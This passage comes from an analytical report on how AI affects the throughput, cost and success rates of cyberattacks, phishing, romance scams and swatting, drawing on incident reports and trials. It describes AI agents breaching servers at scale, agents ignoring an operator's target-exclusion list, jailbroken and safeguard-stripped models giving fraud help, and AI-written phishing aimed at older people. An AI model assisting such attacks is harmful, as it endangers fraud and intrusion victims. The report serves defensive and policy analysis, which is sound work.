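In the pharmacy campaign, about one in 376 of the 10,522 visits to the website led to an attempted purchase. Suppose a chatbot had talked to every visitor at a cost of 10 cents each, and the advertiser had paid the retail price for sending the emails. To break even, the advertiser would have needed the chatbot to persuade about one visitor in 18, roughly 21 times the original rate. If the advertiser had owned the botnet and sent the emails for almost nothing, 22 sales would have covered the cost of the conversations, and the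 campaign made more than that. Cheap conversation would therefore help attackers who can already reach people cheaply much more than those who have to pay for access.

Tailored text may also weaken filters that look for many similar messages, but it does much less against defences based on the sender. Of the Storm computers that reported deliveries to the researchers' relays, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist at some point, and better writing would not have taken them off it. Phone companies can likewise refuse calls from a known scam operation, whatever is said on the call. Scammers who use AI still need to collect the money, so pressure on banks and payment companies should still work wherever victims pay through them.

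Crime sold as a service may be a weaker guide, because a buyer who can get technical help from an AI model may no longer need a criminal seller. Police could arrest a kit's developer or seize a booter's website. A company that hosts a model can close a customer's account, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some criminal sellers would still have customers, because a denial-of-service attack takes a great deal of network capacity as well as skill, and a ransomware gang has to launder what it collects.

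## Throughput and parallelism: how many attacks one operator can run

Throughput is the number of attacks an operator can complete in a given time. It cannot be worked out from the cost of an attack alone. One way to raise it is parallelism, which means running many attacks at once.

An operator can raise throughput without doing any single attack faster. Suppose that a scammer needs three weeks to win each victim's trust. One conversation at a time allows about 17 attempts a year. With 1,000 conversations running at once, the scammer can complete about 17,000, although each still takes three weeks:

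throughput = number of attacks running at once / time each attack takes

Cost is also separate from throughput. In an eight-hour day, an operator can run only eight attacks that cost ten cents each but need an hour of attention, but can run as many $50 attacks as the budget allows if they need no attention.

### The tightest limit

An operator needs computing power, time to supervise, accounts and other infrastructure, and victims within reach. Whichever runs out first limits how many attacks the operator can run. An operator with computing power for 10,000 attacks a day, 5,000 reachable victims and enough accounts for 2,000 attacks will complete only 16 a day if that is all they have time to supervise.

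One operator can complete 16 attacks in eight hours if each takes 30 minutes of human work (480 / 30). If AI takes over all but 1.5 minutes of that work, the same person can complete 320 (480 / 1.5). If each attack also occupies one AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself) for an hour, 40 agents can complete 320 attacks in eight hours, and the operator can just keep up. More agents would only create a queue of work waiting for the operator. Cutting the human step to 15 seconds would raise the operator's limit to 1,920, given enough agents, and the supply of accounts would then be close to becoming the next bottleneck.

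The result also depends on when the human work comes. If the operator works only after an attack succeeds, spends 30 minutes on each success, and one attempt in 100 succeeds, an eight-hour day is enough to handle 16 successes, or about 1,600 attempts. Labour then limits how many successes the operator can exploit, but not how many attempts they can make.

Criminals can remove human delays without AI, for example when a group that specializes in break-ins passes its access to another group. According to *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, so nobody has to wait for someone else to log on.

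### How much computing a campaign needs

Computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on attacks that consist of text, images or speech. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, simulated the hardware needed for four kinds of campaign. The simulations assumed small AI models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most of the workloads were based on past cases.

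| Campaign | Assumed workload |
|---|---|
| Phishing inside one company | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees in two weeks |
| Political botnet | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 accounts in two weeks |
| Sexual extortion | About 100,000 faked nude images in roughly a month |
| Voice-cloning fraud | One live conversation, with each reply ready in one or two seconds |

Puri measured the processing power and memory speed that each step used on a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. The simulations then varied the model's size, the length of the messages and the time available. Puri widened the resulting ranges by a factor of ten at each end to allow for work the simulations left out and for more efficient software. Much of the range for every campaign fell within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost thousands of dollars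 second-hand, would provide more capacity than even the upper estimates require.

The botnet can run on so little hardware because it doesn't need to generate text quickly. Puri allowed for up to 100,000 posts of up to 100 tokens each over at least 15 days, an average of fewer than eight tokens a second.

But writing posts is only part of running a botnet. A single account would have to post every 19 seconds, day and night, to publish 65,000 posts in two weeks, and it would be easy to spot. That is one reason to spread the posts over 13,000 accounts. Puri did not simulate opening those accounts and keeping them open. The phishing simulation likewise assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts needed for the fraud. The voice simulation covers one conversation, so it does not establish how many calls a computer could handle at once.

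None of the simulations tests whether victims would believe the messages, pay or call the police. Puri also acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns well enough. But small models are improving. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach one benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, although developers may have tuned some models to the benchmarks. The paper makes a good case that a shortage of computing power would not stop these campaigns, but it does not show that one person with a desktop computer could complete them.

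### More than 600 firewalls in five weeks

Break-ins provide better evidence of throughput because investigators can count the compromised machines. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. The attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, whose technical skill AWS judged to be low to medium.

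The attackers used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write software and sort through stolen data. AWS believes that the same output would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. AWS did not measure this, but the attackers' files support its judgement. They contained so many different custom tools that AWS would normally have attributed them to a well-resourced development team.

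The attackers got in through weak passwords, not through a flaw in the firewalls. The owners of these devices had left the management page open to the internet and required no second form of identification. Criminals were guessing passwords automatically long before language models existed, so AI may have contributed less to the 600 break-ins than to the work that followed.

That work went much less well. The attackers stole complete sets of login details from several organisations and went after backup servers, possibly to prepare for ransomware. But they largely failed to exploit known software flaws inside the victims' networks. Owners had installed the fixes or closed the necessary connections, or the flaw did not affect their version. The AI services supplied technically accurate commands, but the attackers could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan. They generally gave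 up on well-defended targets and looked for easier ones.

Some organisations owned several of the 600 firewalls, so there were fewer victims than firewalls. AWS does not report how many attempts failed, so nobody can work out a success rate from its account.

### A print server flaw and hundreds of agents

A campaign that began on 31 August 2026 is a better test of how fast one operator can exploit software flaws. Four days earlier, the maker of PaperCut, print-management software for schools and offices, had announced two serious flaws in it. An operator used AI agents to develop an attack and broke into the first real victim in just under four hours. The next morning, the operator launched hundreds of agents. GreyNoise (2026), which studies attackers using decoy systems, counted at least 440 compromised servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Hundreds of agents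 also acted together in the July 2026 Hugging Face breach.

The agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At that pace they would have broken into about 1,500 in an hour, but they broke into only 78 in the first hour, and the campaign didn't reach its total until the following day. A peak rate can therefore greatly overstate what an operator can sustain.

One reason was probably a shortage of targets. Blackpoint Cyber, a security company that found the operator's files on an open server, reports in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* that the software could handle up to 200 targets at once. The operator had collected lists with more than 15,000 entries, but after filtering, the first full run had only 517 targets. Doubling the number of agents might have shortened the run, but it would not have added targets.

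The agents also failed often. Blackpoint found a summary of 291 failed targets from 1 September. Only 12 had timed out, and in about three-quarters of cases the attack had got part of the way. The software sorted failures by cause and could retry for up to 100 rounds. Tracking hundreds of half-finished break-ins would have taken a person a lot of time. The techniques were familiar, and Blackpoint considers this saving in human effort to be AI's main contribution.

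According to GreyNoise, the agents collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations. This took between five and 144 minutes, but at some victims several days passed between the break-in and full control, only because the operator had not followed up. This fits the idea that human attention had become the bottleneck, but the operator may have planned to sell the access and let the buyers do the rest.

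Supervising the agents so little also had a drawback for the operator. The operator had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the victims included nine servers in South Africa and five in Brazil, both on the list. GreyNoise does not know why the agents ignored the list.

A system that Google described in November 2026 needed even less attention. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, it ran around the clock, comparing website software before and after security fixes to identify the flaws. It then attacked sites that had not installed the fixes, without anyone approving the attacks. Google said it had not previously seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in through them "without a human in the loop". The system's server held data stolen from victims, so at least some attacks had worked. When each attack takes almost no human time, an operator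 is more likely to be limited by the number of vulnerable websites and the work of making money from stolen data.

All three operators left files on publicly accessible servers, which is how investigators learned so much about them. More careful operators may achieve quite different results, and their campaigns are harder to count.

### The time between disclosure and attack

Throughput matters most when the number of targets is shrinking, as it does after a software maker releases a fix and owners install it. An operator who can attack ten machines a day will reach at most 300 in the first month, while one who can attack 500 a day may reach that many on the first day, before most owners have read about the fix.

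Security companies measure how quickly attacks begin, but they use different start and end points. Google's researchers count from the release of a flaw's fix, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their averages since 2018. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts from publication to when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its list of exploited ones.

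| Source | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Average time from fix to exploitation | 63 days (2018), −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time from publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |

All three intervals shortened, but AI cannot explain most of the change in the longest series. The average had already fallen 64 days by 2024, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches were "the direct result of AI". A negative average means that attacks typically began before a fix existed, so installing fixes faster would not have prevented them. In October 2026, for example, details of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, leaked early. *The Exploit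 Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), published by the investment firm a16z, reports that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out.

If AI mainly helps attackers learn from published fixes, its effect should be clearest in the weeks just after publication. Chart data in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's article, show 75 flaws in the first half of 2026 whose first known exploitation came one to 31 days after publication. The figure for all of 2025 appears to be 80, so the rate may have nearly doubled. Garrity still describes early exploitation as steady, at roughly 200 flaws, because that total also includes flaws exploited on or before the day of publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that those made up 23.6% of newly exploited flaws in 2024 and 29% in 2025. Their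 share was 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The possible rise is what one would expect from AI, but it rests on small numbers and only six months of 2026.

Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. About 30% of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year before the first known attack, and 55 had been public for more than four years.

The companies disagree on how many flaws attackers exploited. VulnCheck counted 495 for the first half of 2026, compared with 239 in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and 82 on CISA's list. VulnCheck found that the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% and published flaws by 45%, but Flashpoint recorded only an 8% rise in published flaws. Rapid7 (2026) reported that newly exploited flaws had risen by as much as 40%. Garrity concludes that people have exaggerated the danger of AI-assisted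 discovery so far, whereas Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation.

Neither conclusion shows how many attacks an operator can run. The PaperCut campaign adds two flaws to these lists, and it would have added the same two if the operator had attacked one school instead of 395 organisations. The number of victims could therefore increase greatly while the count of exploited flaws stays steady.

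### Defenders have limited hours too

AI can also find flaws faster than people can fix them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws so that developers can fix them before attackers find them. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published entries in the public catalogue of flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those. More than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy.

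Garrity takes the low number of published flaws as evidence of hype. It could equally reflect the time people need to confirm each finding, tell the developer, and write and test a fix. If checking a finding took an hour, checking all 23,019 would take one person more than 11 years of full-time work. The number is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because some findings may be mistaken, trivial or still confidential.

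Once developers publish a flaw, every organisation that uses the software has to decide how urgently to install the fix. A 45% rise in published flaws adds to that work even if attackers ignore most of them. Attackers do not seem to exploit AI-found flaws unusually often. Garrity found that they had exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws.

CISA now recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. That would have been fast enough for PaperCut, since the first break-in came four days after the announcement. But a school with one technician cannot treat every update as an emergency, so it needs to know which few flaws attackers are likely to use.

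### Bans, rate limits and noise

Closing an attacker's account stops the work until the attacker finds another. This is most useful against people who depend on one service. The FortiGate attackers used at least two, and the PaperCut operator used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes models for anyone to download. The system Google found used several models, some of which ran on the operator's own computers. Puri warns that closing accounts makes offline models more attractive. Bans may still force attackers onto weaker models, which would lower their success rate even if they made as many attempts.

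Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time. If a service allows 1,000 requests an hour and an attack takes 50, one account can support 20 attacks an hour, and an operator who wants 320 needs 16 accounts. Like bans, these limits don't apply to a model running on the attacker's own hardware, although the hardware's capacity also limits throughput. Running too many tasks at once can also slow an operator down. During the PaperCut campaign, the operator noticed performance problems and changed the number of simultaneous tasks against American targets.

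Hundreds of attacks from the same few machines are also easier to recognise than one careful intrusion, and blocking a shared address can protect many targets at once. GreyNoise had been tracking one of the addresses behind the PaperCut attacks since early July, almost two months before the campaign. This did not prevent the break-ins, because each organisation has to act on the information or use a service that does. An alert read the next morning would also come too late where the agents took as little as five minutes to gain full control of a network. In at least one case, an automatic filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack.

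## Success per attempt in phishing and fraud

Running thousands of scams at once achieves little if hardly anyone falls for them. Phishers used to have to choose between sending everyone the same email, which cost almost nothing but rarely worked, and tailoring an email to one person, which is known as spear phishing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) notes that hand-made phishing had impressive results but took a lot of time, and that the sender had to research the target, know the target's language and be good at manipulation. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If AI could tailor an email for a few cents, attackers would no longer have to choose between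 a low cost and a high success rate.

But success can mean that the recipient of a phishing email clicks a link, replies, types in a password or loses money, and people drop out at every step, as they did in the pharmacy spam campaign. Researchers can't ethically steal passwords or savings, so most experiments stop at the click.

### The 2024 trial behind the best-known figures

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people, whom they had recruited through university flyers and mailing lists. The participants had given their affiliation and field of work, and expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups and recorded who clicked a link:

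| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The human experts in the trial wrote a single email about research jobs open to every discipline and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The trial therefore did not test whether AI can match human experts at tailoring emails. The groups were also small. About 14 people clicked on the fully automated emails, and the 95% confidence interval for that click rate runs from about 35% to 71%.

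The trial's evidence about labour is more striking. When the researchers did the AI's work by hand for four people, each email took about 34 minutes, most of it spent on research. The AI system did the same job for about four cents, and the information it gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In simplified form, their calculation is

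hourly profit = (click rate × share of clicks that pay × payoff − cost per email) / hours per email − hourly wage

The trial measured the click rates, but no one in it lost money. The $136 payoff is an industry estimate. For the share of clicks that lead to a payoff, the researchers used the rates (0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%) at which visitors to legitimate online businesses become customers. The wage is what the phisher could earn in an ordinary job in either the United States or Russia.

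Expert-written phishing is profitable in only one of these six combinations, the one with a 7.9% conversion rate and a Russian wage. In that case the experts make $6.10 an hour and the automated system makes $338.60, about 55 times as much. The automated system makes more because each email takes one minute instead of 30, while the click rates are the same. The model also omits the work of turning a click into money, so the researchers accept that their profit estimates are probably too high. If that work took an hour for each paying victim, the ratio would fall from 55 to about 17.

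Building the system also costs an estimated $16,120 in labour. A phisher would need 2,859 targets to break even at the highest conversion rate and 54,123 at the lowest. AI-written spear phishing therefore favours people who plan to attack on a large scale.

The click rates leave out emails that never arrive. Heiding and colleagues had to keep revising their spam email until mail programs stopped blocking it. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a defence, and it caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. If a filter that good checked every message, a 54% click rate could fall to about 1.5% of emails sent. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to show that such a filter would be usable, because its true false alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

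Later publications have repeated these results, which can make one small trial look like several. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), reports the same 101 participants, click rates and profit estimate. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 also gives click rates of 54% and 12% and a possible 50-fold increase in profit, but these figures come from the 2024 trial, not from Microsoft's own customers.

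### A larger trial with lower click rates

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 7,700 recipients, as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Starting with only an email address, their software searched the web for information about the recipient, and AI models running on the researchers' own computers turned the results into a profile and then an email. For comparison, the researchers also sent generic emails and emails they had tailored by hand.

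The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-tailored emails and 24.2% for hand-tailored ones. AI-tailored emails had about the same advantage over generic emails written by a person as over those written by a model. Fluent writing alone therefore seems to have made little difference, and the advantage came from knowing something about the recipient.

These rates are much lower than those in the 2024 trial, probably in part because Heiding and colleagues' participants had told the researchers what they worked on and were expecting emails. Czybik and colleagues' result is a better guide to attacks by someone who has only a list of addresses. Their study also compared AI with people who tailored each email, which the earlier trial did not, and the people did more than twice as well as the AI.

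Even so, an attacker with a long list might prefer the AI. Czybik and colleagues estimated that tailoring costs about $0.03 an email, and they found public information on 3,310 users. The table uses their click rates for a list of that size, and Heiding and colleagues' figure of 34 minutes for each hand-tailored email.

| Email | Click rate | Clicks from 3,310 emails | Cost of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
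| Generic | 3.9% | 129 | None |
| AI-tailored | 10.0% | 331 | About $100 |
| Hand-tailored | 24.2% | 801 | About 1,900 hours of work |

Tailoring with AI brings in 202 more clicks than the generic email, at about 49 cents each. Tailoring by hand would bring in another 470, but even at the Russian wage in Heiding and colleagues' model ($5.47 an hour), each of those extra clicks would cost about $22. Under that model's assumptions, a click is worth between $0.82 and $10.74 to the attacker. At every value in that range, AI tailoring would pay for itself and hand tailoring would not. Hand tailoring would still make sense against a few valuable targets, such as a company's finance director.

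On this evidence, AI achieves less than half the success rate of hand tailoring, at a tiny fraction of the cost. However, the result comes from one university and covers only clicks. It may understate what attackers can do, because the researchers used freely available models without trying to optimise them. People with a low to medium amount of public information about them clicked most often, so more information did not always help.

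### Older people

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two groups for older people in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link in at least one. The paper describes these people as "compromised", but the link only led to a page explaining the study, and nobody gave up a password or lost money.

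The rate per email was 12 in 268, or 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails in Czybik and colleagues' trial. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI made the messages more effective. Heiding and Lermen suspect that the volunteers were more cautious than usual because they knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days.

One of the people who clicked, a retired doctor of 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. That scam failed only at the last stage, yet a click rate would have counted it as a success.

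### Romance scams

Many of the most expensive frauds depend on weeks of conversation rather than a single email. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, also known as pig butchering. Many of them were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted strangers and built their trust. Senior staff then took over to persuade the victims to invest.

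Most of this labour consists of scripted text conversations, which a language model could plausibly handle. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. Some gangs were testing ways for one worker to hold several AI-assisted conversations at once. But the insiders had not seen AI run a whole scam, and they said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

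To find out whether AI could do the trust-building, the researchers had 22 people chat with two partners on WhatsApp for a week. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the participants believed both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI.

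The comparison has weaknesses besides its size. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, so the choice of app may explain some of the difference. The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their university jobs, so they had much less practice than a professional scammer. Because participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, the trial did not measure how many strangers would answer a first message or keep replying.

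Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings, and Gressel and colleagues present the 46% as a measure of trust, not a forecast of financial loss. Insiders expected people to keep handling the final stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of work. If AI took over the earlier conversations, the senior staff who close the deals could become the bottleneck.

### Persuading people to part with money

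Newer evidence on conversation involves real money, although the request was honest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of skilled persuader in a series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. For the last experiment, they hired 18 professional canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

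Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The share of people who gave anything rose only six percentage points more with the AI than with the canvassers, so much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts.

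This is stronger evidence than a click, but the situation was still quite different from fraud. The participants were giving away a small bonus they had just received, and the charity was real. A fraud victim hands over their own money, often after friends or a bank have warned them. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants had another chance to give about four and a half months later, though that matters less to a fraudster, who may need only one payment.

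The other experiments suggest why AI did so well. AI beat elite competitive debaters at changing people's views on political issues. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

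A scammer posing as a lonely stranger would arouse suspicion by sending 294 words in under a second. Gressel and colleagues' agent had to write short messages, make typing errors and wait before answering, so it lost the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues identified. AI may therefore be only about as persuasive as a skilled person in scams that depend on seeming human. But if it costs less than that person's wages, more scams would be profitable even if AI were no more persuasive.

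Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that reaching people may matter more than persuading them. Participants in the political experiments spent a median of 14 minutes in each conversation because they were in a paid study. A scammer has to get past a platform's account checks and then get a stranger to reply.

### The claim that AI-assisted fraud earns 4.5 times more

None of these experiments measured what criminals earn. Chainalysis found that cryptocurrency scams with financial links to sellers of AI tools took in 4.5 times as much on average as scams without such links. This figure is widely repeated as a comparison between AI-assisted fraud and other fraud.

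This comparison has the advantage of counting money instead of clicks, but it cannot show that AI caused the difference. Large, well-organised gangs probably buy more tools of every kind, and they would earn more than small gangs without them. Suppose that large gangs make $5 million per scam and small ones make $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 60% of the scams with links to AI sellers belonged to large gangs, but only 5% of the others did, the first group would earn 4.4 times as much on average even if the AI tools were useless. (These figures are invented.)

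The comparison may also put many AI users in the wrong group. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which do not require paying a criminal seller in cryptocurrency, so a gang like theirs could count as having no link to AI. This error could hide a real benefit from AI, and the true effect might be smaller or larger than the figure suggests. To measure it, researchers would need to follow gangs before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar gangs that did not.

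The 2024 phishing trial coincidentally gives the same 4.5-fold figure, because 54% is 4.5 times 12%. That ratio compares click rates among a few dozen university affiliates and does not measure what scams earn.

### Poor advice and effective messages

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to get an employee to send money. Law enforcement and policy experts checked that the scenarios were realistic.

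The researchers divided each fraud into six stages, from planning to expanding the operation, and asked two questions about each stage. Some versions stated a criminal purpose and others gave an innocent reason for asking. This produced 20,088 evaluations. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales:

- **Actionability** measures how close an answer comes to something a fraudster could use directly. A refusal scores 1, generic information scores 2 and ready-to-use material scores 4.
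- **Information access** measures whether the answer brings together more than a person could easily find with a web search.

On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues concluded that current text models offered little practical help with complex fraud.

That finding is compatible with the trials on people because the trials measured something different. Mai and colleagues graded the advice a model gives a would-be fraudster. In the phishing and romance trials, capable researchers had already planned the attack and built the software, and they measured how people responded to the messages. A model can give poor advice on setting up a fraud and still write an email that one recipient in ten clicks on.

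Many real fraudsters also don't need the advice. The gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied already had detailed playbooks and training, and used ChatGPT for language work that looks harmless out of context. Heiding and Lermen point out that a malicious message can be identical to a legitimate one. For this reason, three commercial moderation tools correctly identified no romance scams when Gressel and colleagues tested them on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. One of the tools did flag 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contained obvious threats.

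The 88.5% is also an average over models and wordings, but a fraudster can choose whichever works best. Answers were more useful when the questions gave an innocent reason. Among models altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of answers scored at least 4 on actionability. If each try were independent, a fraudster using one of those models would get something ready to use after four or five tries on average. The most helpful model on this scale was an altered version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a desktop computer. Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to help more, so safeguards seem to have mattered more than ability.

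The study is therefore most informative about whether well-protected models turn novices into fraudsters, and its results suggest that they mostly did not. It is much less informative about how many more people an experienced gang could defraud, because it did not measure the cost of a conversation or how a victim would respond. The researchers also relied on experts to judge what a web search would have turned up, and did not have anyone run the searches. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could score differently.

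Mai and colleagues tested only text. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* warns that AI-generated images, audio and video, which are common in reported AI fraud, might help criminals more or less than text does. The phishing, romance and persuasion trials also relied on written messages, so their success rates cannot be applied to phone calls. A voice agent has to speak at roughly human speed, which would remove much of the advantage AI had over the debaters. It could still sound like a relative or a bank employee, and criminals would not have to pay a human caller for the calls that fail.

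## Swatting, hoax threats and harassment: attacks not made for money

A fraudster needs victims who pay and a way to collect the money. Someone who sends armed police to a stranger's house needs neither, so the difficulty of cashing out, which limits much fraud, does not protect the victims of swatting and harassment. These attacks still cost something, though. The attacker spends time and effort, may pay someone else to act, and risks arrest. A person will attack, roughly speaking, if

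attention, revenge or amusement > time and effort + any fee + (chance of being caught × punishment)

Nobody can put a dollar figure on the left-hand side, but a fall in any cost on the right should still lead to more attacks. Plenty of people have wanted to frighten an ex-partner or get out of a school exam, and most never act on it. More of them might if it took only one typed sentence and seemed to carry no risk.

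### What a hoax costs each side

The cost-imposition ratio compares what an attack costs other people with what it costs the attacker:

cost-imposition ratio = (responders' cost + victims' cost) / attacker's cost

In May 2023, Alan Filion, a Californian teenager, falsely reported a mass shooting at a mosque in Sanford, Florida. About 30 officers responded, according to WQCS's *Teen gets 4 years in prison for hundreds of interstate ‘swatting’ calls* (2025). If each officer spent an hour on the call, at $60 an hour, the response cost $1,800. That is 24 times the attacker's cost, if we assume it was the $75 that one swatting service charged to close a school.

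That counts only police time. When a hoaxer reported a gunman at Villanova University in Pennsylvania in August 2025, the alert lasted from 4:35 pm until 6 pm. If 5,000 people hid for those 85 minutes and their time was worth $15 an hour, the cost to victims would be about $106,000. Adding the same police bill would give a ratio of more than 1,400. At the University of Kentucky, police responded to a similar call within two minutes and used campus cameras to confirm that there was no threat. The university never had to send a campus-wide alert, as WTOP's *College campuses nationwide rocked by dangerous ‘swatting’ incidents* (2025) reported. A quick check like this can prevent most of the cost to victims even when the call gets through.

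One dollar figure for police costs comes from the offenders, who had reason to exaggerate. According to Fox News' *Romanian national learns fate for swatting US officials*, Filion and an associate boasted of making more than 25 swatting calls in a day and of wasting over $500,000 of public money in two days. If they made 50 calls in those two days, each cost $10,000, or 133 times the $75 fee.

The ratio measures how lopsided an attack is, not how much harm it does. If software halved the attacker's cost, the ratio would double, but nobody would be worse off unless more attacks followed. The ratio also depends on whether it counts punishment as well as money. Filion's 48-month sentence is about four days in prison for each of his more than 375 calls, a much heavier burden than $75. But he was 16 when he made most of them, and a teenager who doesn't expect to be caught won't take prison into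 account.

### Which callers used a synthetic voice?

The best evidence of a synthetic voice comes from Torswats, a Telegram account that sold hoax threats. In 2023, Vice reviewed 35 recordings the account had posted and judged that 33 used a computer-generated voice, which seemed able to answer operators' questions almost in real time. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed an automated voice in one of these cases, a bomb threat that locked down a high school. The use of synthetic speech in the others is well supported but unconfirmed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* notes that the tool remains unidentified, so it may have been an ordinary text-to-speech program.

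It is less clear whether Filion also used a synthetic voice. He admitted to making more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, for profit and recreation, and he too advertised his services online. But the Justice Department's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* mentions neither Torswats nor synthetic speech, so the conviction does not settle the question.

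At least one caller in the 2025 wave of university hoaxes was human. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* attributes false reports at 10 or more American universities between 21 and 25 August to a group called Purgatory. Researchers from GPAHE, an organisation that tracks extremism, listened in on the group's voice chat while a man phoned a university security office and several police departments and other members laughed. He claimed to be under house arrest already, so fear of the police evidently did not deter him. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a juvenile member of Purgatory who, they said, had chosen the targets at random. The Justice Department's announcement, *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”*, does not mention synthetic speech.

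In August 2026, a bomb threat led Wheatland Union High School in California to cancel classes. KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that the caller's voice was AI-generated. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) describes a call in March 2026 in which an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 and threatened to set off a bomb. Neither source explains how anyone determined that the voice was AI-generated. The *Public Safety Threat Report* also covers hoaxes that emptied university campuses and closed zoos in early 2026, but does not link them to synthetic speech.

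### Counting the calls

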